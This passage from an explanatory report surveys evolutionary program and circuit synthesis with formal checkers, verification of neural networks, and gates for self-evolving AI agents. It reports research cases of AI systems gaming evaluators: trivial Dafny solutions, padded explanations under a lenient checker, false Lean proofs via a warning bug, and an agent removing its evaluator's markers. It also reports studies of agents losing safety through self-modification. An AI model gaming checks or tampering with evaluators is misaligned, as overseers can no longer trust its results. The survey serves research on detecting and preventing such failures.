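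No comparison of evolution with reinforcement learning is as clean. The brevity experiment is evidence that the algorithm has a real but narrow effect, since GRPO sometimes found an exploit that an evolution strategy with the same reward did not. The large random drift is also specific to evolution strategies, and it would occur even with a perfect reward because it accumulates in directions the reward hardly affects. With both approaches, gaming increases as optimization continues. It increased during o3's training, and also when code agents took more steps with no change to their parameters. Repairing the evaluator would therefore reduce gaming more than switching between reinforcement learning and evolution.

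## Demonstrations: evolution with a formal checker inside the loop

Some researchers have used a formal checker instead of tests on sample cases to evaluate candidates in an evolutionary search. Their searches have produced programs and circuits that come with a proof, and these are the best evidence against the view that evolved programs and circuits can't be verified.

### Programs scored by a model checker

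*Synthesis of Parametric Programs using Genetic Programming and Model Checking* (Katz and Peled, 2014) describes a method the two had developed over several years. It combines model checking with genetic programming, the branch of evolutionary computation that evolves programs. The user supplies the permitted instructions and variables and a specification in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what is always true or eventually happens. The search stores each program as a tree and mutates it by replacing, inserting or deleting branches. A model checker then checks every new program against the specification.

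An ordinary model checker answers only yes or no, which gives a search almost nothing to work with, because nearly all random programs fail and all failures score the same. Katz and Peled therefore grade each property on four levels:

1. No execution of the program satisfies it.
2. Some executions satisfy it.
3. The only executions that violate it pass up a chance to satisfy it over and over, forever.
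4. Every execution satisfies it.

The score combines these grades, with a small deduction for length to discourage useless code. A program gets no credit for making progress while it still breaks a safety rule. The search stops when a program reaches the top level on every property, even if it lost a few points for length.

### From specification to program: mutual exclusion

Their main example is a classic problem in which two processes share a resource that only one may use at a time. Each process repeats four stages forever: other work, a waiting protocol, the critical section in which it uses the resource, and an exit protocol. Katz and Peled evolved only the waiting and exit protocols. Both processes run the same code and communicate through three shared bits.

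The central requirement is

$$\Box\,\neg\,(p_0 \text{ in CS} \,\wedge\, p_1 \text{ in CS})$$

where □ means "at every moment" and CS is the critical section. This requirement is far too weak by itself, since two processes that wait forever will never collide. The full specification rules out that solution and several other easy ones.

| Requirement | Example of a bad protocol it excludes |
|---|---|
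| The processes are never in the critical section together | No waiting at all |
| A process that has used the resource eventually returns to its other work | Getting stuck on the way out |
| A process that wants the resource while the other doesn't eventually gets it | Strict turn-taking, which fails if one process never takes its turn |
| A process that starts waiting eventually gets the resource | Always favouring the same process |

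Each run began with 150 random programs and lasted up to 2,000 rounds. In every round, the search picked five programs, made 150 mutants of them, and put back five of the resulting 155, with higher-scoring programs more likely to be chosen.

Many runs first found a protocol that used only two of the bits, one for each process to signal that it wanted the resource. If both signalled at once, process 1 withdrew and process 0 did not. The processes never collided or blocked each other completely, but process 0 could keep returning while process 1 waited forever. One such program scored 94.34. A mutation then added a line to the exit protocol that recorded, in the third bit, which process had used the resource last. No other line read that bit yet, so the addition only made the program longer and its score slightly worse. Later, another mutation changed the condition of the inner loop so that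 it did read the bit, and the score rose to 96.70. With clearer variable names, the result is

```
wants[me] = 1
while wants[other] == 1:
    while last == me:
        wants[me] = 0
    wants[me] = 1
(critical section)
last = me
wants[me] = 0
```

When both processes want the resource, the one that used it most recently lets the other go first. This satisfies every requirement and closely resembles Dekker's algorithm, a well-known human-written solution. The useless line survived because selection favoured only higher scores, whereas a (1+1) search would have discarded it.

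A proof is practical here because the system is tiny. If each of the two processes can be at about eight points in its code, three bits give at most 8 × 8 × 2³ = 512 combined states. The checker can visit them all and look for cycles in which a process waits forever. Testing can easily miss faults in such protocols, because they often appear only when the steps of the two processes interleave in a particular order. With some extra building blocks, the search also found two protocols that are arguably simpler than Peterson's algorithm, another well-known human-designed solution.

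### Proofs about calculations, and the limits of the method

For programs that calculate something, Katz and Peled used an SMT solver, which determines whether a logical formula has a solution. Let φ describe the permitted inputs, η what the program computes, and ψ the requirement. The solver looks for a solution to

$$F = \varphi \wedge \eta \wedge \neg\psi$$

Any solution is an input on which the program fails. If there is none, the program is correct for every permitted input.

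One task was to average two whole numbers, rounding down, without letting any intermediate result overflow. An early candidate added the numbers and halved the sum. The solver refuted it with a pair of large inputs. In eight-bit arithmetic, for example, 200 + 100 wraps round to 44, which gives an average of 22. The next candidate halved each number first, which fails when both are odd, because 3 and 5 become 1 and 2 and add up to 3. The third was

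$$(X \text{ and } Y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(X \text{ xor } Y)$$

which adds the bits that the numbers share to half the value of the bits in which they differ. The solver proved it correct for all inputs. Each counterexample also became a test for later candidates, since running a test is faster than calling the solver. A candidate could overfit these tests, but that would not get it accepted, because acceptance required the proof.

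Katz and Peled acknowledge that the method has narrow limits. The solver version handles only programs without loops, on numbers of a fixed width. The model-checking version needs a finite number of states, and few interesting programs are both finite and fully describable in temporal logic. A sorting program should work on lists of any length, and a network protocol on any number of machines. No algorithm can model-check every such family. For these problems, Katz and Peled check many particular sizes and accept a program on what they call "ample evidence", which is a thorough form of testing. They used this approach on α-core, a published protocol for coordinating several processes. They first evolved arrangements of processes until one exposed an error, then evolved a correction. The correction passed on the arrangements they had collected, but they did not prove that it works on all others.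 The search may also find nothing, and the user often has to adjust the specification or the scoring by hand.

### Circuits with a proven error bound

Evolution with a checker has gone much further in hardware. Image processing and neural networks can tolerate slightly wrong arithmetic, so engineers save chip area and power by using approximate circuits. They still need to know how wrong a circuit can be, and testing a sample of inputs is an unreliable way to find out. A multiplier for two 16-bit numbers has about 4.3 billion possible inputs. Sekanina (2021) reports in *Evolutionary Algorithms in Approximate Computing* that an estimate of the worst error from 100 million random inputs can be off by far more than 10%.

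Češka, Matyáš and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Verifiability-Driven Strategy for Evolutionary Approximation of Arithmetic Circuits*, prove a bound on the error instead. For an exact circuit G and a candidate C with m output bits, they define the worst-case error as

$$\mathrm{WCAE}(G,C) = \max_x \frac{|G(x) - C(x)|}{2^m - 1}$$

with the outputs read as whole numbers. The user sets a limit T. A candidate that stays within T scores its own size, and smaller is better. Any other candidate scores infinity. To find out which applies, the system feeds the same inputs to G and C in an auxiliary circuit that outputs 1 whenever the difference exceeds the limit. It translates this circuit into a logical formula and gives it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make such a formula true. If no such values exist, the error stays within the limit for every input.

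The search is a (1+1) loop that starts from the exact circuit and changes a few gates or connections at a time. It calls the solver only for candidates no larger than the current best. The solver may still need less than a second for one 16-bit multiplier and several minutes for another with nearly the same structure. Offspring of a circuit that is hard to verify tend to be hard to verify too, so a single such parent can stall the whole run.

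Češka and colleagues therefore limit the solver's effort. The solver guesses values and backtracks when a guess fails, and they cap the number of backtracks that may involve any one variable. They preferred this cap to a time limit because the cap reflects the structure of the circuit. A candidate that exceeds it scores infinity, even if its error is acceptable, so the search moves towards circuits whose error bounds are quick to prove.

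The table shows the median size of the evolved circuits with a worst-case error of at most 0.1%, as a percentage of the exact circuit's size.

| Cap on backtracks | 16-bit multiplier, 1 hour | 16-bit multiplier, 6 hours | 31-bit divider, 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37.7 | 35.5 | 55.1 |
| 2,000 | 37.0 | 33.4 | 55.2 |
| 20,000 | 86.2 | 38.5 | 47.5 |
| Adaptive | 36.7 | 33.5 | 50.4 |

A low cap lets the search try many more multiplier candidates in the same time, but it excludes most of the divider circuits worth finding. The adaptive version raises the cap when improvements become rare and lowers it when they are frequent, so it does reasonably well on both circuits.

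The exact 16-bit multiplier has 1,525 gates. The team also shrank a 24-bit multiplier of 3,520 gates to about 16% of its size at the same error limit, and worked on a squaring circuit with 4,336 gates. Earlier methods that produced a proof had not gone beyond multipliers of 8 to 12 bits.

Evolution need not produce designs that nobody can analyse, because selection can favour candidates that are easy to prove correct. The search will then find such candidates, though it will discard some good ones that are hard to prove correct. The candidates also consist of ordinary logic gates without feedback, so a logical model should describe them far better than it described Thompson's circuit.

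The bound still has to suit the application. For a 16-bit multiplier, 0.1% of the output range is about 4.3 million, so a circuit could return zero for 2,000 × 2,000 and remain within its proven limit. That error may not matter in a calculation dominated by large products, but it would make the circuit useless in a calculator. A limit on the relative error would exclude such a circuit, and Češka and colleagues say that only the auxiliary circuit would have to change.

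### Trivial programs that satisfy a specification

A proof remains valid however many candidates were tried before it, but a search can still exploit a requirement that is too weak. Tan's MIT thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), describes how this happened in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that tries to prove that code meets the conditions written above it.

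Tan used GRPO to train the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 618 programming exercises. Each exercise had a description in words, a formal specification and an empty function to fill in. An answer received a reward of 1 if Dafny verified it, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 if it altered the specification or switched off the verifier. The average reward on 265 unseen exercises rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

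Tan then read the model's logged answers to five of the unseen exercises. In one, about packing cowbells, the specification required only that the result not be negative, and the model returned zero, which doesn't solve the packing problem. In another, about the remaining area of a farm, the specification included a function that calculated the answer, and the model called it. That program gives the right answer, so the fault lies more in the exercise than in the program. Five exercises are too few to estimate how much of the 0.581 came from such shortcuts.

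Tan used reinforcement learning, but an evolutionary search with the same verifier could accept the same programs. Katz and Peled's length penalty would even favour them, because few programs are shorter than a single line that returns zero.

To repair the data, Tan had a language model rate 2,334 Dafny tasks for difficulty, for how well the specification matched the description, and for how much of the solution it gave away. Filtering left 1,149 tasks, including 196 of the 677 from the original source. When the model was trained on these, its reward on unseen tasks peaked at 0.247 but fell to 0.097 by the end. A later version showed the model the verifier's error messages, allowed it up to four attempts, and subtracted half a point for tampering with the specification or bypassing the verifier. The share of unseen tasks it solved rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. This result is lower than the original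 0.581 but more meaningful, though it still depends on a language model's ratings of which specifications were sound.

The problem is worse when a model writes the specification too. Dafny will verify any program against the condition "true", which requires nothing. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) penalises such empty specifications. It runs the program on some inputs, replaces the real outputs with false ones, and rewards a verified specification according to the share of false outputs it excludes.

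For example, a program might return the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. The false outputs might be 14, 100 and 3 for the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, and 99 for the empty list. A specification that covers only non-empty lists and requires the result to be at least as large as every element rejects only the 3, so it receives a quarter of the available reward. If it also requires the result to be in the list, it rejects 14 and 100 as well and receives three quarters. On a benchmark unlike the training data, this method verified about 50% more specifications than ordinary supervised training did, and the specifications scored about 26% higher at rejecting false outputs.

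Such a specification describes what the program does, which may differ from what it was meant to do. If given GenProg's sorting program that always returned an empty list, the method would reward a specification saying that the output is always empty. That specification would be accurate but wouldn't help anyone find the fault. A specification can expose an evolved exploit only if someone derives it from the program's purpose.

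### What a generous checker costs

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) measures how much damage a slightly too lenient checker does. The experiments used policy gates, which are sets of rules that allow or block an AI agent's use of a tool. Each gate considers ten features of a request, such as its purpose and target. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a computer can work out exactly which ones were responsible for any decision. The researchers trained a language model to explain the decisions and scored how accurately it named the responsible features.

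When the exact score served as the reward, accuracy on gates the model had never seen rose from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 in two runs. A lenient checker tested only whether the features the model named were enough to settle the decision. Because this checker couldn't penalise irrelevant features, the model learned to name more and more features when rewarded by it. The lenient score reached 0.940 while true accuracy fell to 0.667.

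The team had found the weakness before training, when they wrote explanations of known quality, compared them in pairs, and saw that the lenient checker misranked about 21% of them. The damage went in the same direction in all ten replication runs, although its size varied. The study used reinforcement learning on one narrow kind of task, but anyone planning an evolutionary search could test an evaluator the same way, with a few good and bad candidates written by hand.

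### False proofs that a checker accepted

A good specification offers no protection if the checking software accepts an invalid proof. In the proof-checking language Lean, a small core program called the kernel checks every step. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) explains that this makes language models useful for writing proofs, because they can propose whatever looks plausible and the kernel will reject what is wrong. This also requires the software around the kernel to report the kernel's results correctly.

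Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, tested DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a language model specialised in Lean proofs, on 659 competition problems. Lean lets authors leave a gap in an unfinished proof and normally warns about it. The model's developers had already reported that the model sometimes exploited a fault that suppressed this warning. In the new tests, some of its proofs compiled and passed the standard search for gaps but still depended on an unproved step.

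| Method | Attempts per problem | Problems apparently solved | Solved after an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search guided by Lean's verdicts | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search guided by Lean's verdicts | 128 | 44 | 25 |

With 128 attempts, the audit removed 44% of the solutions from independent attempts and 43% of those from the guided search. The search found more false proofs and more genuine ones, in about the same proportion, so Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the false proofs to the search.

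Their audit has Lean list every assumption on which an accepted theorem rests. An unproved step appears in that list even when the usual warning is missing. They ran the audit on every accepted proof by three models on four benchmarks, and found that no proof by the other two models depended on an unproved step. Any search that uses a proof checker as its evaluator can add this precaution with little effort. The audit still relies on Lean's kernel, and it can't show that the formal theorem matches what its author meant.

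### How far verification reaches for neural networks

Evolved protocols and multipliers are small, and their parts have exact logical meanings. Many evolved agents are neural networks, for which the usual question is whether an output property ψ holds throughout a region X of possible inputs:

$$\forall x \in X:\ \psi(f(x))$$

Here f is the function the network computes. The region might contain every version of a stop sign photograph with each pixel changed by at most a small amount, and the property might be that the network still classifies them all as stop signs.

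Leading tools calculate bounds through the network, layer by layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give an example of how the simplest bounds lose precision. Let x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and let one layer compute y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. Both results lie between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds them, a tool that keeps only these ranges calculates bounds of −4 and 4 for the sum. The sum is actually 2x₁, which stays between −2 and 2. Such losses grow with depth. Better methods track how the quantities depend on the inputs. When the bounds are still too loose, a tool can split the region and examine each part, but this can take exponentially long. Memory is another limit, because the standard tools need the network's weights and the matrices for the bounds to fit on a single graphics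 processor.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the latest edition of the field's annual competition in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. These are some of the networks in that edition.

| Network | Parameters | Property to check |
|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | The system remains stable |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The classification survives a change of 1/255 in every pixel value |
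| Image classifiers for 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | The classification survives small changes to the image |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The classification survives changes to anything from one pixel to all of them |

The figure of 138 million shows the scale the competition attempts, but it is little evidence of how well anyone understands such a network. The competition included 18 questions about VGGNet-16, each about changes to a particular image. A proof that small alterations to one picture of a dog won't change the network's classification does not extend to other pictures. The two transformers are more relevant to language models, which have the same general design. Their proposers kept them shallow and narrow because transformers are so hard to verify, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

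The competition also shows that verifiers need checking themselves. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. The organisers generally don't know the right answer in advance, so they detect a false claim of proof only if another tool finds a genuine counterexample. Rounding adds some doubt, since many verification methods assume exact arithmetic but computers run networks with limited precision. AI is also making verifiers quicker to build. An AI coding assistant, directed by two researchers at Stony Brook University over two months, largely built vibecheck, which Ladner and colleagues ranked second.

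### The distance to an agent built on a language model

The model that Tan trained has seven billion parameters, about 50 times as many as VGGNet-16 and roughly 90,000 times as many as the larger of the two vision transformers. Work on verifying language models is at an early stage. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports bounds for a transformer with 265,000 parameters, at about 54 seconds per input. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reaches the scale of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, but at that size it verifies only the choice of the right closing quotation mark, on a stated set of prompts. The proof covers a component that the researchers built rather than the mechanism the original model had learned, and they found a counterexample outside those prompts.

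Larger computers would not close the whole gap. An agent calls its model many times, and each action changes what the model reads next, whereas VNN-COMP covers a network's response to a single input. Sasaki (2026) describes a companion competition on networks that control a physical system over time, which is closer to what an agent does. That kind of verification needs a mathematical model of the controlled system. Engineers can write one for a vehicle, but nobody has one for the web or for the people an agent deals with. Nobody can yet write "does not mislead the user" as a property of a network's outputs, either.

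Formal verification can do more for the ordinary software around the model. A policy gate like those Arunkumar and colleagues studied has few enough possible inputs for a computer to check every decision it can make. If all of an agent's tool calls have to pass through such a gate, the agent's owner can prove that certain calls will never get through, whether people, reinforcement learning or evolution produced the agent. The proof doesn't cover what the agent does with the calls the gate allows.

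## Agents that keep changing after they have been verified

A proof about a policy gate or an evolved multiplier covers only the version the checker examined. Gordon's *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* shows how to keep such proofs up to date for agents that keep evolving after deployment. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's First Law, under which a robot may not harm a human or allow one to come to harm. Gordon considers that law too general to implement and replaces it with rules a computer can check, such as never deleting a user's file.

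### Verify, adapt, reverify

Each agent follows a plan with a finite number of states. For every state, the plan lists the actions the agent may take. The next state depends on the action the agent takes and on what the other agents do. The plan doesn't determine which permitted action the agent will take, so a proof about the plan holds however the agent chooses.

Before release, people or an evolutionary algorithm develop the plans, and a model checker verifies them. In the field, each agent keeps a single plan and changes it in small steps. After each change, the agent with the most computing power combines the plans and checks the required properties again. If the check fails, the agent can go back to the old plan and try a different change, or repair the new plan. Gordon leaves methods of repair to later work.

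In Gordon's example of two rovers and a lander, the far rover F passes samples to the intermediate rover I, which takes them to the lander L. Two of the required properties are

$$P_1 = \Box\,\neg(\text{I-deliver} \wedge \text{L-transmit}), \qquad P_2 = \Box\,(\text{F-deliver} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{L-receive})$$

where □ means "at every moment" and ◇ means "eventually". P₁ is a prohibition: the intermediate rover must never deliver while the lander is transmitting. P₂ is a promise: whenever the far rover delivers, the lander must eventually receive. Gordon's model checker confirmed both for the original plans.

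### Changes that need no new check

Suppose the lander's transmitter is damaged, and the lander deletes the action "transmit" from its plan. Both properties are certain to survive. A plan S amounts to the set of action sequences it permits, written 𝓛(S), and it satisfies a property if every one of those sequences does. Deleting an action can remove sequences but can't add any, so for the new plan S′

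$$\mathcal{L}(S') \subseteq \mathcal{L}(S), \quad\text{and therefore}\quad S \models P \;\Rightarrow\; S' \models P$$

where ⊨ means "satisfies". The argument works for any property that temporal logic can express. It even covers promises, although a deletion might seem able to cut the path between a delivery and its receipt. Gordon's plans run forever, so a sequence that gets stuck halfway no longer counts as permitted. This also means that a plan with no permitted sequences satisfies every property, much as an empty list counts as sorted. Gordon therefore notes that the agent must separately check that it hasn't made its plan useless.

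Now suppose the lander alters one transition instead. Under the original plan, if the lander transmits while the intermediate rover is receiving, the lander moves to its receiving state, but under the new plan it stays in its transmitting state. If the far rover delivers at that moment, the intermediate rover moves to its delivering state, where it can only deliver. The lander can still transmit, and if it does, the two break P₁. The original plans could never reach this combination of states.

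Gordon proved that the same kind of change can't break a prohibition when an agent makes it to a plan that all the agents share. The change becomes risky when each agent adapts its own plan, because a harmless-looking change to one plan can allow new combinations with the others.

| Change | Prohibitions such as P₁ | Promises such as P₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Remove an action or transition, or narrow its conditions | Still hold | Still hold |
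| In a joint plan, redirect an action to the current state or to an existing next state | Still hold | Check again |
| Make the same redirection in one agent's own plan | Check again | Check again |
| Add a transition, or widen its conditions | Check again | Check again |

Redirecting an action can break a promise because the agent may now go round in a loop forever without giving the promised response.

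### Rechecking only what changed

When a new check is needed, Gordon uses the old proof to shorten it. The old plan satisfied the property, so any new violation must involve the changed transition. The general method starts from the state that changed, follows the altered action and searches only what can happen afterwards. In the worst case this takes as long as a full check, because every state may be reachable from the changed one.

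A much faster method works when an agent widens the conditions on an existing transition in a joint plan. The transition still leads to the same state, so the checker only has to examine the newly permitted actions. For a prohibition, it checks that none of them is forbidden. For a promise, it checks that none of them triggers a further obligation and that, if the old actions supplied the promised response, the new ones do too.

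Gordon measured the time savings on randomly generated plans for three agents with 45 states each, which gives 45³ = 91,125 joint states. For promises, a full check averaged 2,871 seconds, or about 48 minutes, over 30 runs. The fast method took about six millionths of a second, nearly half a billion times faster.

That figure applies to one type of change and one class of property. The full check also did more work, since it found every violation, an average of 12,553 per run, while the fast method only accepts or rejects the change. The fast method never accepts a plan that breaks the promise, but at this size half of its verdicts were false alarms. Gordon replies that discarding good changes is acceptable when testing another takes so little time. For arbitrary changes to separate plans, the general method was about eight times faster than a full check for promises and a few hundred times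 faster for prohibitions.

### Safety before and after self-evolution

Agents built on language models now change themselves in far less orderly ways. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" for cases where an agent's attempts to improve itself lead to unintended harm. They studied changes to four parts of an agent: its model's weights, its memory, its tools, and its workflow, or how it divides a job among several calls to the model.

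Two of the experiments tested the agent on RedCode-Gen, a set of requests for harmful programs, before and after it improved itself on ordinary coding tasks.

| What changed | Agent | Refused, before → after | Produced the harmful program, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | SE-Agent, using Qwen3-Coder-480B | 99.4% → 54.4% | 0.6% → 20.6% |
| Workflow | AFlow, using Qwen2.5-72B | 36.3% → 5.6% | 54.4% → 83.1% |

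SE-Agent had spent three rounds on software problems and recorded strategies that worked. The model's weights were the same in both tests, and only its input text differed. The comparison can't show whether the strategies caused the damage or whether any large amount of coding advice would have done the same.

The best workflow AFlow found in 20 rounds of search looked innocuous. It generated three solutions independently, then used a further step to produce a final answer from them. Shao and colleagues found that this step could favour the most detailed solution, which for a harmful request may be the most harmful one. A rough calculation suggests another reason for the drop in refusals. If each attempt refuses independently with probability 0.363, and the agent refuses only when all three do, it refuses with probability 0.363³, or about 4.8%. That is close to the measured refusal rate of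 5.6%, although real refusals are unlikely to be independent.

Changes to the weights did damage more gradually. Shao and colleagues tested models trained by Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model sets itself coding problems and learns from solving them. All of them became less safe. When they repeated the training and tested two models every ten steps, safety declined slowly over 200 steps. Another agent, which operates a computer, stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

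Memory could also fail suddenly. In a simulated customer-service job, the researchers gave the agent ten test queries after every ten rounds. Its results were stable through round 50 but had collapsed by the next test, at round 60. Shortly before the collapse, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings.

Each of the 25 cases in the tool experiments instead gave the agent a harmless task for which it might build a tool, then a similar but riskier one. For example, the agent might write a tool to unpack an archive, then reuse it on an archive designed to write files outside the chosen folder. Averaged over eight models, 65.5% of cases ended unsafely. The researchers also hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn them into tools. The most cautious of six models refused only 7.28% of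 the 371 samples. These figures show that new tools are a serious risk, but not that a previously careful agent became careless.

### Results for later models

In February 2026, some of the same researchers published further experiments with eleven newer models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). They tested the effect of memory with ten cases in each of four fields. The agent faced a new request either without memory or with a record of past actions and the feedback they had received. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses without and with memory for four of the models.

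| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 50 | 0 → 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 → 90 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 20 |
| Grok 4 | 40 → 70 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 70 | 10 → 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

In the service cases, ten of the eleven models gave unsafe responses at least 90% of the time once they had the memory. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave none in 40 cases. Because the researchers designed the cases, these figures measure how readily a model follows a misleading record, not how often an agent would build one up by itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did reuse unsafe tools in 40% of the relevant cases and accept 86% of the malicious projects, compared with ranges of 24–56% and 82–95% across all eleven models.

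Both teams tried simple remedies, usually a reminder in the prompt. Shao and colleagues told SE-Agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, which raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. A safety reminder in AFlow's final step raised its refusal rate from 5.6% to 13.1%. For one Absolute-Zero model, extra safety training raised the share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%. None restored the original level of safety.

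Reminders to inspect outside code helped some models much more than others. Gemini 3 Pro's acceptance of malicious projects fell from 95% to 3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 86% to 3%, but Kimi K2's fell only from 88% to 87%. In the memory test, a reminder eliminated GPT-5.2's unsafe responses in the sales cases but had no effect in the service cases, where all ten remained unsafe. A remedy therefore needs testing on the specific model and job it is meant for.

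Self-modification doesn't always make an agent less safe. Liu and colleagues also let agents running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The agents could rewrite the file that holds their core instructions. The researchers then gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and attacked each with 30 web pages containing hidden instructions. The share of successful attacks fell for every model, with the largest drop from 53% to 33% and the smallest from 3% to zero. Some of these differences are tiny, since a single attack counts for 3.3 percentage points. The researchers attribute the improvement to what the agents read, since 34 of the 100 most popular posts discussed safety. If they are right, the effect of self-modification depends heavily on what an agent learns from.

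### Why retesting establishes less

Gordon's agents can renew a proof after every change because the plan lists everything they may do, and each property refers to the same list of actions. Nobody has such a list for a model with 480 billion parameters and a growing memory, or a formula that defines a harmful request, so researchers who study these agents have to rerun a sample of cases. Even if the cases are chosen at random, ten passes out of ten are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence.

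Gordon's most useful theorem also fails for prompts and memories. Removing an action from a finite plan can't add behaviour, but removing a sentence from an agent's memory can, especially if the sentence was a warning. The theorem does hold for permissions enforced by ordinary software. If an agent loses access to a tool and nothing else about its permissions changes, the software still blocks every call it blocked before.

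Changing an agent's harness can invalidate its test results even if the language model stays frozen. *HarnessRisk* (2026) tested 14 combinations of models and harnesses on 128 cases and found that the models' safety rankings varied markedly from one harness to another. An agent that rewrites its own harness therefore needs to be tested again.

### A proof or a test for every change

One response is to let an agent change itself only when it can justify the change. The strictest version is the Gödel machine. It rewrites itself only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*).

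Because such proofs are hard to obtain, *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with a statistical test. The agent may use any method to find a candidate new version. The system then freezes the candidate and compares it with the current version on fresh cases, which the search can't have adapted to. It adopts the candidate only if the evidence of improvement is strong enough.

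A 5% risk of error may be acceptable for one change, but over 100 independent tests of useless changes the chance of at least one wrong acceptance would be above 99%. Wu and colleagues therefore set a total error budget δ for the agent's whole life and divide it among the tests. One possible division gives the k-th test

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)} = \delta\left(\frac{1}{k} - \frac{1}{k+1}\right)$$

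All terms in the sum cancel except the first, so the shares never add up to more than δ. The chance of ever adopting a change that brings no improvement is at most the sum of the individual risks, so it is also at most δ. Rejected candidates use up their shares too, and restarting the system must not reset the count.

The cost is that later tests need stronger evidence. For scores between 0 and 1, the paper shows that a simple test will detect a true improvement of μ with probability at least 1 − β if the number of fresh comparisons satisfies

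$$n > \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha_k)} + \sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\right)^2$$

The table applies this formula to an improvement of 0.05, with a 90% chance of detecting it and a total budget of 5%.

| Test number | Share of the error budget | Fresh comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | about 9,500 |
| 10 | 0.045% | about 14,700 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | about 20,100 |
| 1,000 | 0.000005% | about 25,200 |

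The number of comparisons needed per test rises slowly, but 1,000 tests at this precision would take about 23 million comparisons in total, though more efficient tests would need fewer. If the agent can't collect more evidence for later tests, it will miss more improvements. In one simulated setting with at most 512 observations per test, the chance of accepting a real improvement was 28.7% at an error level of 5%, but only 4.6% at the stricter level allotted to the tenth test.

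Whether the extra testing is worthwhile depends on the task. Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 histories of a program that repeatedly adjusts how finely it calculates integrals. When a change needed only eight quick comparisons to be adopted, 76.5% of the histories included at least one change that was no improvement. With the full gate, none did, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but the gate required 8.9 times as many comparisons. An ordinary 5% test for each change, with no lifetime budget, also let through no such changes and needed slightly fewer comparisons than the gate. On a stricter version of the same task, the quick comparisons made no errors either, so the gate added comparisons without any benefit.

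The researchers also applied the gate to an image classifier. The gate accepted one update that improved accuracy by 11.9 percentage points on fresh draws from a fixed set of images. It then rejected another that had gained 0.4 points during development but nothing on the fresh draws. Each confirmation took about half a minute, while all the training took about four hours. Confirmation would take much longer for an agent that has to complete a whole software project for each comparison.

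### What a gate leaves unprotected

Such a gate certifies an average score on a declared task. If the score measures only coding ability, the gate could admit a workflow that writes better programs but rarely refuses harmful requests. Wu and colleagues state that their result doesn't limit rare catastrophic losses.

Adding a safety score helps, but most useful changes won't make an agent safer, so a gate that requires higher safety scores would reject nearly everything. The usual alternative is to accept changes that lower safety by no more than a small tolerance. Over many updates, this allows a gradual decline, which statisticians studying updates to medical software call "bio-creep". With a tolerance of one percentage point, 20 updates could lower safety by 20 points without any exceeding the limit. Comparing each candidate with the original version as well as the latest one would prevent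 that, provided the tests remain relevant to the agent's work.

The agent must also be unable to alter the evaluator, the fresh cases or the record of how much of the error budget it has used. Wu and colleagues treat these as a protected layer, and any change to them needs a separate justification. An agent that removes the markers its evaluator relies on, as one did in the Darwin Gödel Machine, can pass a gate without improving. Even with a sound evaluator, a fixed lifetime budget may eventually stop progress. If the strength of evidence from any one test is capped, the expected number of changes the gate will accept is finite.

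*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) uses a similar error budget in a broader system. Sengupta also points out that most statistical guarantees assume the tasks and the evaluator are independent of the learner. A self-evolving agent influences both, so the guarantee no longer applies, although the agent may still behave well. Sengupta doesn't prove that the combined system is safe, and left the gate on harness changes out of the live coding runs because it took too long.

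Changes that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. *SafeEvolve* (2026) describes a method that changes one part of the harness at a time and runs the old and new versions on the same tasks, so that any difference can be traced to that change. But *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) reports that existing gates don't analyse how changed parts interact. For example, a note in memory that refunds earn high ratings does little harm while the agent can't pay refunds, and a refund tool may be safe without the note. A test of the whole agent would catch the combination only if one of its cases happened to involve both. Gordon's model checker finds such combinations because it examines every joint state, which is also how it would find the problem with the lander's altered transition.

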